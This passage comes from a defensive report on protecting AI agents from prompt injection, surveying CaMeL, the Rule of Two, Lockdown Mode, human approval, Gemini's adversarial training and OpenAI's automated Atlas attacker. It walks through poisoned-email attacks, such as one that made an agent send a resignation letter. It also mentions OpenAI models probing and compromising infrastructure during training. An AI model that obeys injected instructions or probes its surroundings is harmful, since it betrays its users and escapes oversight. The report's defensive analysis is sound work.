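The Hugging Face case is also a poor comparison of access control with other defences, because OpenAI had turned some of them off. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of a commercial product. A separate model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the attempts OpenAI tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them, but they suggest that defences around the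 model could have prevented much of the attack.

Such defences can also block legitimate work. When Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Its staff had to use GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own servers instead.

Access control can also fail against a capable attacker because it depends on software without serious flaws. OpenAI's agents found new flaws in the service that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI concluded that least privilege, isolation and strong authentication remain vital, but that no single control is safe to rely on.

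The two breaches are a good reason to fix shared, forgotten and over-privileged accounts early, since doing so would have helped whether the intruder was a thief or an AI agent. But they don't show that a company with well-managed accounts should put additional money into access control rather than testing or filters.

### What zero trust costs

A company has to adopt zero trust in stages. It first has to find its accounts, including those used by forgotten scripts, and work out what access each one needs. Then it has to put an enforcement point in front of each resource, though some older systems were not built to work with one. After that, it has to keep reviewing accounts as people and software change, because a single review at the start would not catch later errors. The over-powerful account at Hugging Face came from a setting that was years old.

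Access controls also slow people's work. Employees have to log in more often, and a legitimate request sometimes fails because it comes from a new laptop or an unusual place. Emergency measures can be more disruptive. After the Drift breach, Salesforce disabled all connections with Salesloft's products, even for customers who had lost nothing. OpenAI said its first new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

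Agents make this trade-off harder because their usefulness depends on what they can access. OpenAI says its original rules balanced security against research needs, since some tasks required access to web pages or software packages. A company that connects an assistant to its email and files faces the same choice, usually with fewer security staff.

Taking permissions away can also have side effects. OpenAI found that its models were especially likely to probe their surroundings during training when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, so an ordinary office assistant may behave quite differently. Even so, a company that restricts an agent should check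 that the agent can still do its job, and that it stops and reports the problem when it can't.

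## Limiting what a deceived model can do: Google DeepMind's CaMeL

Ordinary access rules can't distinguish between an assistant acting for the employee who made a request and one acting for a stranger whose email it has just read. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a design that is meant to prevent the stranger's text from controlling what the assistant does.

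### Why prompt injection may have no cure

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, as NIST and many security specialists do, because SQL injection has a cure. Programmers can write the database command in advance and pass whatever a visitor types separately, so the database never treats it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because they only predict what text comes next. Training and labels can make a model favour its instructions, but they don't create a firm boundary.

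David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix the flaw in an ordinary program, but David C expects that attackers will always be able to confuse a language model. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. They should assume that a successful attacker can use every tool the model can use, and limit those tools with ordinary software rather than rely on keeping malicious text away from the model. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

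David C recommends that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Applied strictly, this rule would make an email assistant nearly useless, because it would lose access to the company's files whenever it opened an email from outside. CaMeL avoids this problem by using two models, so that the one with the privileges never reads the email.

### How CaMeL works

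CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design, which works roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside text. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted version of the Python language.
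2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, such as finding a date in an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which the privileged model never sees.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. The tags record where the value came from and who may read it.
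5. Before each action, the interpreter checks a policy. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that look at the action, its inputs and their tags, and then allow or deny it.

The dual LLM pattern separated the two models but had no tags or policies. The CaMeL paper points out that this left a gap, because hidden instructions could still make the quarantined model return a false value. An attacker couldn't add a step to the plan but could change the address that a planned step sent a document to.

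### A poisoned email, step by step

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to find the contact address in a supplier's latest email and send the signed contract there. The privileged model might write this program:

```
message = latest_email_from("supplier")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the contact address", message)
contract = open_file("signed contract")
send_email(to=address, attachment=contract)
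```

An attacker has taken over the supplier's account and hidden two instructions in the email. One tells the assistant to forward everything in the finance folder to an outside address. The other gives the attacker's address as the supplier's new contact.

The first instruction fails even if the quarantined model tries to follow it, because that model has no tool for opening folders or sending mail, and no line of the program does what the attacker wants.

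The second gets further, because the quarantined model returns the attacker's address. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing it came from an email. When the program reaches its last line, the interpreter checks the company's policy, which might allow contracts to go only to addresses in the supplier directory. The attacker's address isn't there, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks the employee to approve it.

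The result depends on the policy. If the company had no policy, or trusted any address that appeared in a supplier's email, the attacker would get the contract. If the employee had only wanted a summary, the hidden text could still have made it misleading, as in the phishing emails that Barracuda found. CaMeL wouldn't prevent this, because it controls actions and a misleading summary doesn't require a forbidden action.

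### Security and usefulness on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service. Testers plant malicious instructions in the material the agent reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo to compare several defences with GPT-4o, now an old model. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they used the figures its creators had published.

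| | No defence | CaMeL | Filter on what tools return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, no attack | 83.0% | 53.6% | 74.1% |
| Tasks completed, under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% | 69.2% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but without an attack it completed about a third fewer tasks than the undefended agent. It also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. (These tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge for each one. They have nothing to do with login tokens.)

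Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own filter also stopped every attack, and it reduced usefulness less than CaMeL did. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. CaMeL's perfect score is more reassuring than the filter's, because a filter has to recognise each attack and new wording might get past it, whereas CaMeL's planner writes the program before either model reads the attacker's text.

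Later tests by other researchers found larger losses. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the rival completed 59. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands, who also have a competing system, ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with newer models. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but succeeded in only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks, about half as many as with the policies off.

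Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of banking task and attack by what the attacker needed. In 97 of them, the attack required an action the plan would never contain, so separating the two models was generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain what the attacker wanted, such as a payment. A company could therefore leave out the policies and keep much of the protection at a lower cost, but it would be exposed on tasks where the assistant already has a reason to move money.

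CaMeL seems to reduce the performance of stronger models less. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. A model that is better at programming can presumably anticipate more of what a task will need. But these tests ran without the policies, so the results don't include the drawback that Garby and colleagues measured.

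In the same study, on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. These results give a reason to doubt that strong models need CaMeL. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on them, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt, and a large red teaming exercise with adaptive attackers found successful attacks on every leading model it covered.

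### Where the protection stops

Some tasks let a document determine what the assistant does. If an employee tells the assistant to pay whatever bill is in a file, an attacker only has to replace the bill. CaMeL's creators treat such cases as outside its scope. Garby and colleagues found a more extreme case when they turned CaMeL's policies off and asked it to read a file and follow the file's instructions exactly. The privileged model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named, which gave the file's author control of the assistant.

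CaMeL's tracking of values can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret through a step that it skips. For example, a program might start with a marker that labels an account as rich and erase the marker only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the marker stays, and anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. CaMeL tags a value as secret only when a step changes it, so the surviving marker has no tag. An attacker would find it hard to get such a program written without reaching the privileged model. Still, CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is complete, and its creators consider such a proof an important direction for future work.

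CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages, and gave each its own CaMeL. They asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated the database's contents as untrusted. But the coordinator put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as trusted and planned the email to the outsider.

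In their solution, agents send instructions and data separately, and an interpreter blocks any instruction containing text from a tool. No attack succeeded in their tests of this version, but it completed 3.2 percentage points fewer tasks than ordinary CaMeL on AssetOpsBench. Ordinary CaMeL had already cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, so few attacks got through the gap between agents on this benchmark, though an attacker who knew about the gap could target it.

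Agents that look at a screen and click are harder to protect, because the privileged model has to write its plan without seeing the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the model write branches for many possible screens. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls, compared with five on AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. An attacker could still influence which branch the agent took, for instance by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice to make the agent click on it. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click can have almost any effect.

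### Simpler limits: the Rule of Two and Lockdown Mode

A company can apply some of the same thinking without a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an agent working without supervision have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes input that might come from an attacker.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

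These resemble Willison's three conditions for data theft, but the third here also covers harm inside the company, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three should have its actions approved by a person or checked in some other reliable way.

The email assistant has all three, so the company would have to restrict one. It could let the assistant read email only from trusted senders, but this fails if an attacker takes over a supplier's account. It could keep private data away from the assistant, but then the assistant couldn't do much of its work. The most practical choice is probably to let the assistant write only to trusted recipients unless an employee approves the message. Meta also allows an agent to change its restrictions partway through a session. For example, an agent could research on the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens internal files.

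This rule is much easier to apply than CaMeL but less precise. It treats an assistant that has read one strange email as suspect for the rest of the session, while CaMeL can tell whether an address came from the email or the employee typed it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it does not prevent lesser harms, such as false information in an answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a ready-made restriction of this kind, an optional setting that limits how ChatGPT connects to external systems. Browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request can carry data to an attacker's server. The setting also turns off Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads, among other features. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

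Lockdown Mode mainly protects against data theft. A poisoned document can still mislead the model, but the model has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI says most users don't need it and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. Administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, but each exception may give an attacker a way to get data out. For a company mainly worried about leaks, Lockdown Mode is an easy place to start, but it would turn off much of what makes an email assistant useful.

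### Human approval

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both fall back on asking a person for approval, but people who see the same question all day stop reading it.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, in which one request per session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

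Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its classifier. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had less to lose than an employee would. But even if real employees did several times better than 13.6%, human approval would still be a weak defence.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed over 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving an agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats. However, people catch more threats when they are looking for them, and these players knew it was a test and about a third of the commands were dangerous. Many players also blocked harmless commands, and only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

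The best reply to this objection is to ask people less often and about more important things. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans for reasons unrelated to security, but they were evidently reading them. CaMeL can help because its interpreter needs to ask only when an action fails a policy. It could also use its tags to warn the employee that a payment address came from an outside email, which is more useful than just asking whether to send a message. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

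### Who writes the policies, and is the lost usefulness worth it?

Asking less often requires good policies, which someone has to write and keep up to date. The CaMeL paper lists this work among the system's main limitations. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, admits he struggles with existing permission systems and is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security rules. A company could write the policies centrally, but it would need to revise them whenever it connected a new tool.

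An addition to CaMeL built by Nikolaou and colleagues might reduce the work. It can turn requirements in plain English into formal rules and check the whole plan against them before any step runs. A security team could require, for example, that the agent never disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a plan breaks the rule, the system shows the privileged model how, and the model can try to repair the plan. This catches some problems before the company has paid for a long run, but someone still has to check that the formal rule means what the company intended.

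The loss of usefulness is harder to fix. In the invented example from the first section, hidden instructions cost the company $200,000 a year. Suppose CaMeL prevented all of that but reduced the number of completed tasks by 35%, as in the GPT-4o results. It would then cost the company more than it saved if the assistant's work was worth over about $560,000 a year. CaMeL would be more worthwhile with a stronger model, or if one successful attack could leak the whole customer database.

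Some researchers accept the loss in exchange for security. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a group from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This suits a company that needs an assistant for a few predictable jobs, since it can write and test policies for them, but it does not suit employees who want help with unpredictable tasks. A company could also use CaMeL only for tasks that combine outside text with sensitive actions.

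### A looser version in Chrome

Google has put part of the idea into its Chrome browser, giving up some security to keep the agent flexible. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual LLM pattern. It checks each action that Chrome's agent proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. The critic receives information about the action but not the raw web page, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly.

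Unlike CaMeL's privileged model, Chrome's planning model reads untrusted pages. It can change its plan as it goes, which suits the web, but a malicious page can also influence that plan. The critic then has to detect the problem, and because it is also a model, it can misjudge an action.

Chrome therefore adds firmer limits. A fixed check lets the model generate only known public web addresses, to keep it from hiding private data in a link. The browser also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task and asks the user before the agent visits a banking site or signs in with a saved password. Google's full design separates sites the agent may only read from those where it may also click and type, but the first release tracked only the second group. Parker says it is hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affect people's actual tasks.

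## Training a model to resist attack: Google's Gemini

Adversarial training tries to make a model harder to deceive, whereas CaMeL limits the harm an attacker can do after deceiving it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind applied adversarial training to Gemini, Google's family of language models. The method comes from earlier work on images, where it is easier to define and test.

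### How adversarial training works on images

An image classifier sorts pictures into classes such as "cat" and "truck". In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong answer.

Small changes can work because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and add up the results. An attacker who shifts every number by 0.03, always in the more damaging direction, moves the total by 3,072 × 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.9, which could easily be enough to change the classifier's answer from "cat" to "truck".

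Adversarial training puts such pictures into the training data with their correct labels. The usual formula is:

```
min over θ of  E(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

- θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- x is a picture from the training data, and y is its correct label.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change, so x + δ is the altered picture.
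- ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, often measured as the largest change to any one pixel value.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make. A common choice is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.
- E(x,y) is the average over all the pictures and labels.

Adversarial training aims to find the parameters that minimise the average of the largest loss an attacker can cause within the permitted change. Suppose a photo of a cat has a loss of 0.1 unaltered and 2.5 after the worst permitted change. Adversarial training tries to reduce the 2.5, whereas ordinary training tries to reduce the 0.1.

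Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large model, so the training program approximates it in K small steps. Each step takes one pass through the model and back to find which pixel changes raise the loss. Updating the parameters takes one more pass, so each update needs about K + 1 passes instead of one. With K = 10, a training run that would have taken one week takes about eleven weeks.

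Adversarial training can also make the model less accurate on ordinary pictures. A faint texture might help a classifier recognise trucks in most photos, but an attacker can fake or erase it while staying within the permitted amount of change to the image. The training teaches the model to rely less on such clues, even though they are usually right. Shi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Tsipras and colleagues showing that this trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable in some settings.

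Even with these sacrifices, the protection is incomplete. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the problem of small pixel changes was still largely unsolved after a decade of research. They also described resistance to such changes as necessary but not sufficient, because a real attacker doesn't have to stay within ε.

### Why language models are harder to train this way

The formula depends on ε, and text has no good equivalent. Someone emailing an AI assistant can write anything, at any length and in any language. Counting changed words would not help much, since deleting "not" can reverse an instruction, while a complete rewrite can preserve its meaning. Rando and colleagues explain that researchers therefore almost always allow unlimited inputs. The "largest loss" is then the largest over every possible text, and nobody can search them all.

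Each step of the search is also harder. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate whether the loss rises, but it can't move a word partway from "send" to "delete". Rando and colleagues reported that people were still better than automated methods at finding the worst inputs. Developers mostly train on attacks they already know work, which doesn't guarantee that the model will resist others.

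Some researchers restore a limit by changing the numbers inside the model instead of the words it reads. Shi and colleagues describe one version, latent adversarial training, which is meant to protect against attacks that nobody has yet written. Small changes to these numbers are easy to define and search, but they don't correspond to any known set of emails. Even if a company's assistant resists all of these changes, the company doesn't know which real emails it will resist.

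Prompt injection is in one way easier to train against than jailbreaking. A program can check whether an assistant sent a passport number to an attacker's address, while deciding whether an answer is harmful often requires judgement.

### How Google attacked its own model

Shi and colleagues used that check. In their main example, a user mentions a passport number in a conversation and later asks Gemini to summarise the latest email. An attacker wrote that email and included an instruction to send them the number. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the email tool with both the attacker's address and the correct number. In another version, the attacker shares a calendar event with the user and tries to make Gemini write the number into the event's description.

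For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 artificial conversations with different private details. The attacker had to find one text that worked across many conversations without seeing them, much as a criminal might send the same email to thousands of people. The researchers measured the attack's success on 500 conversations kept out of the search.

They used three automated methods to write the attacks:

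- A pair of models worked together, one proposing attacks and the other suggesting improvements.
- A search program added random strings to an instruction and kept the strings that made success more likely.
- A branching search, called TAP, developed the most promising attempts and dropped the rest.

All three attack methods used Gemini's responses to refine their attempts. In every setting, at least one method produced an attack that worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70% of test conversations. Creating a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

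The tests were harsher than ordinary use in some ways. They assumed Gemini always opened the malicious message, and they left out the safeguards Google adds around the model in its products. But they covered only simple attacks that needed a single forbidden action.

### Turning the attacks into training data

The researchers then used these attacks to help train Gemini 2.5:

1. They created varied conversations with many different tools and kinds of private information.
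2. They collected attacks that had worked and used a fourth automated method to write thousands more, in different styles and for different situations.
3. They produced a safe response to each attack. To do this, they added a warning to the prompt, had the model answer again and kept the answers in which the attack failed. A separate model then compared each answer with the user's request, without seeing the malicious text, and removed any that still seemed to follow the attacker.

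In the passport example, a good response would summarise the email and send nothing. Google fine-tuned Gemini on responses like this, meaning it trained the existing model further on a small, specialised set of examples. It also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and training strengthens the ones that score well.

A model generated the safe responses, so they resembled its usual answers, which the researchers hoped would limit any damage to its other abilities. They also kept the calendar tool out of the training data to test whether what the model learned would generalise beyond email.

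This process has the same two parts as the formula, a search for damaging inputs and an update that makes them less damaging. But the set of attacks stayed fixed during fine-tuning while the model changed. This takes less computation than searching for new attacks at every update, but it doesn't expose weak points that appear during training.

### Attack success before and after

The researchers ran their three methods again, this time directly against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of the best attack each method found.

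| Setting | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Branching search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Proposer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | Branching search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Proposer and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Random strings | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six rows fell from about 89% to 42%. The training nearly eliminated attacks with random strings but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Some of the protection carried over to the calendar tool, which suggests the model had learned more than how to handle email.

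An average overstates the defence's effectiveness, however, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The success rate of the most effective attack fell from 99.8% to 53.6% for email, but only from 100% to 94.6% for the calendar.

Old attacks made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust than the adaptive tests did. Before the adaptive tests, Shi and colleagues tried 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap when they retested twelve other defences.

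Both kinds of result can help a company estimate its losses. If criminals reuse attacks that worked on an older model, the new model would stop about four-fifths of them. If they develop attacks against the new model and use the calendar route, it would stop only about one in twenty.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues think its greater ability probably made it more vulnerable to attacks in ordinary language. If so, the training helped more than the table suggests. But they used the same three methods to create the training data and to test the result, so an attacker with a different method might do better.

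A defence that needed far fewer resources did surprisingly well. The researchers placed a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar setting, the warning cut the branching search's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which did not have the new training. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.5 was 6.2%.

A warning may not be better than training in general. Shi and colleagues suspect that the warning suits their simple test unusually well and might fail against an attack with several steps. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing private information when the user wants it to, for example when booking a flight. Still, a company that builds its own assistant on a rented model can't retrain the model, but it can easily try a warning.

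### Ordinary ability and the effect of better models

Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training made Gemini harder to attack without noticeably harming its other abilities. They present this as a counterexample to the belief that the method always makes a model worse. Their evidence includes Gemini 2.5 Flash's score of 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from different models. This score matched those of other top models at the time.

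The chat leaderboard score is fairly weak evidence that the training did no serious harm to Gemini's performance. It doesn't show how well the same model would have done without the training, and a chat leaderboard can miss problems with email and other tools. For example, an assistant might become so suspicious that it ignores a supplier's reasonable request to return a form, even after an employee has asked it to deal with the message. Still, Google included the data in Gemini's main training, and it would have had good reason to leave the data out if it had noticed serious harm.

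The trade-off could plausibly be milder than with images. An image classifier may have to stop using clues that usually help it, whereas a language model can learn to put the user's request ahead of instructions in an email, which seldom conflicts with its ordinary work.

Google had run its attacks on successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. Over that time, the models' general ability improved dramatically, but their resistance to attack did not improve as much. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

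A weak model can seem secure because it is bad at following an attacker's instructions. Gemini sometimes tried to obey a malicious email but sent the word "PLACEHOLDER" instead of the private information. Attackers also had more trouble stealing password reset tokens, probably because these were about 65 characters long and harder to copy than a passport number. Attacks that fail for these reasons could succeed more often after the model is upgraded.

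Shi and colleagues expect improvements to require deliberate work, such as training a model to reason about whether an instruction is legitimate. They consider adversarial training necessary but not sufficient, and recommend combining it with outside controls such as CaMeL.

### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

A fixed collection of attacks becomes less useful as the model changes. OpenAI tries to solve this by training an attacker as well as a defender. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser, which can view web pages, click and type on a user's behalf.

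The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trains with reinforcement learning to find successful injections. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the draft several times before producing a final version.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the harm may come only after many steps. If an injection makes the agent open a bank's website, fill in a form and approve a payment, it may not be clear whether the attack has succeeded until the end. OpenAI says its attacker can produce harmful sequences of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas the Gemini tests involved a single action.

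In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox containing an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the resignation letter instead.

OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It also uses the records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the model and the software around it. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can add that technique to the process. By December 2025 it had given all Atlas users a model trained this way.

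OpenAI has an advantage over outside attackers because it can see the agent's full reasoning and they can't. It also says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. This is encouraging because automated attacks had compared so poorly with human ones, but the automated attacker may still have missed the worst attacks.

OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so it is hard to say how much safer Atlas became. OpenAI expects prompt injection to remain a problem and compares it to scams, which are "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says it aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and expensive.

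### Published rates for newer models

Some developers publish attack success rates in a system card, a document that describes the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic's cards are especially useful because some separate the results by setting and number of attempts.

An attack is much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try many times. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a Claude model from late 2025 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, from the same period, did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

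If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 4.7%, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and over 99% for 100. The measured rates were lower, which suggests that the model resisted some attacks almost every time and was much weaker against others. An attacker may therefore gain more by changing the target or the method than by repeating one attack.

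A model's resistance to attack can depend heavily on the setting. According to figures in VentureBeat, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but often failed when it controlled a computer through its screen. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from July 2026.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
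|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding, without extra safeguards | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, without extra safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen control, with extra safeguards | 57.1% by the 200th attempt |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
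| Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |

These results suggest substantial progress since the Gemini study, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. Even Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 used different numbers of attempts and probably different attacks. The rates also don't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training, because developers change many other things between models.

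The zero attack success rate for Opus 5's browser agent is impressive, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% could produce no successes. At that rate, about four of the 200 poisoned emails in the first section's invented example would still succeed. The result also comes from Anthropic's own software, not a customer's tools.

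When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*. Its newer models have continued to improve, but not in every respect. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported there. Anthropic also warns in the card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared. A model that resists a stranger's hidden instructions may therefore still comply when a user openly asks for something harmful.

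Cheaper models are also getting better at resisting attack. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick and repetitive work. This could matter more to many companies than progress in the most expensive models. A company might well use a budget model to sort and summarise every incoming email, which exposes the model to messages from many strangers.

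### Who can use this defence

A company that runs a model with downloadable weights could also train it to resist attacks, as developers do, but it would need a supply of strong attacks, safe responses for the model to learn from, and tests to check that it still does its job. The company would have to repeat much of this work whenever it changed models, and few companies with one email assistant have the staff for that.

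Most customers can only choose a model that its developer has trained well. When they compare published rates, the most useful is one measured in a setting like their own. Opus 4.6's perfect score in restricted coding would have been a poor guide to how safely it could control an employee's computer. A rate for a single attempt is also too optimistic if criminals can keep sending emails. If a test included the developer's extra safeguards, customers should check that their version of the service has them.

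Vendors don't all publish comparable figures, so a company may have to run its own tests with the tools and files that its assistant will use. The way it uses the assistant can reduce the risk further. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account. It also recommends specific requests over broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because broad requests make it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

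A company should repeat its tests when the vendor replaces the model. An upgrade may include better adversarial training, but a more capable model can be easier to attack, as Google found with Gemini.

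## Filters and protected weights: Anthropic's choices for its strongest models

A developer can also put defences around a model, so that someone who bypasses the model's own safeguards still faces another barrier. For its strongest Claude models, Anthropic uses filters that check users' prompts and the model's answers, and security controls that protect the model's weights from theft. On 22 May 2025 it introduced stricter versions of both, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. It published a detailed explanation of how it matched these defences to the harm it feared.

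### What triggered the decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules that ties a model's protections to its abilities. A model reaches one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

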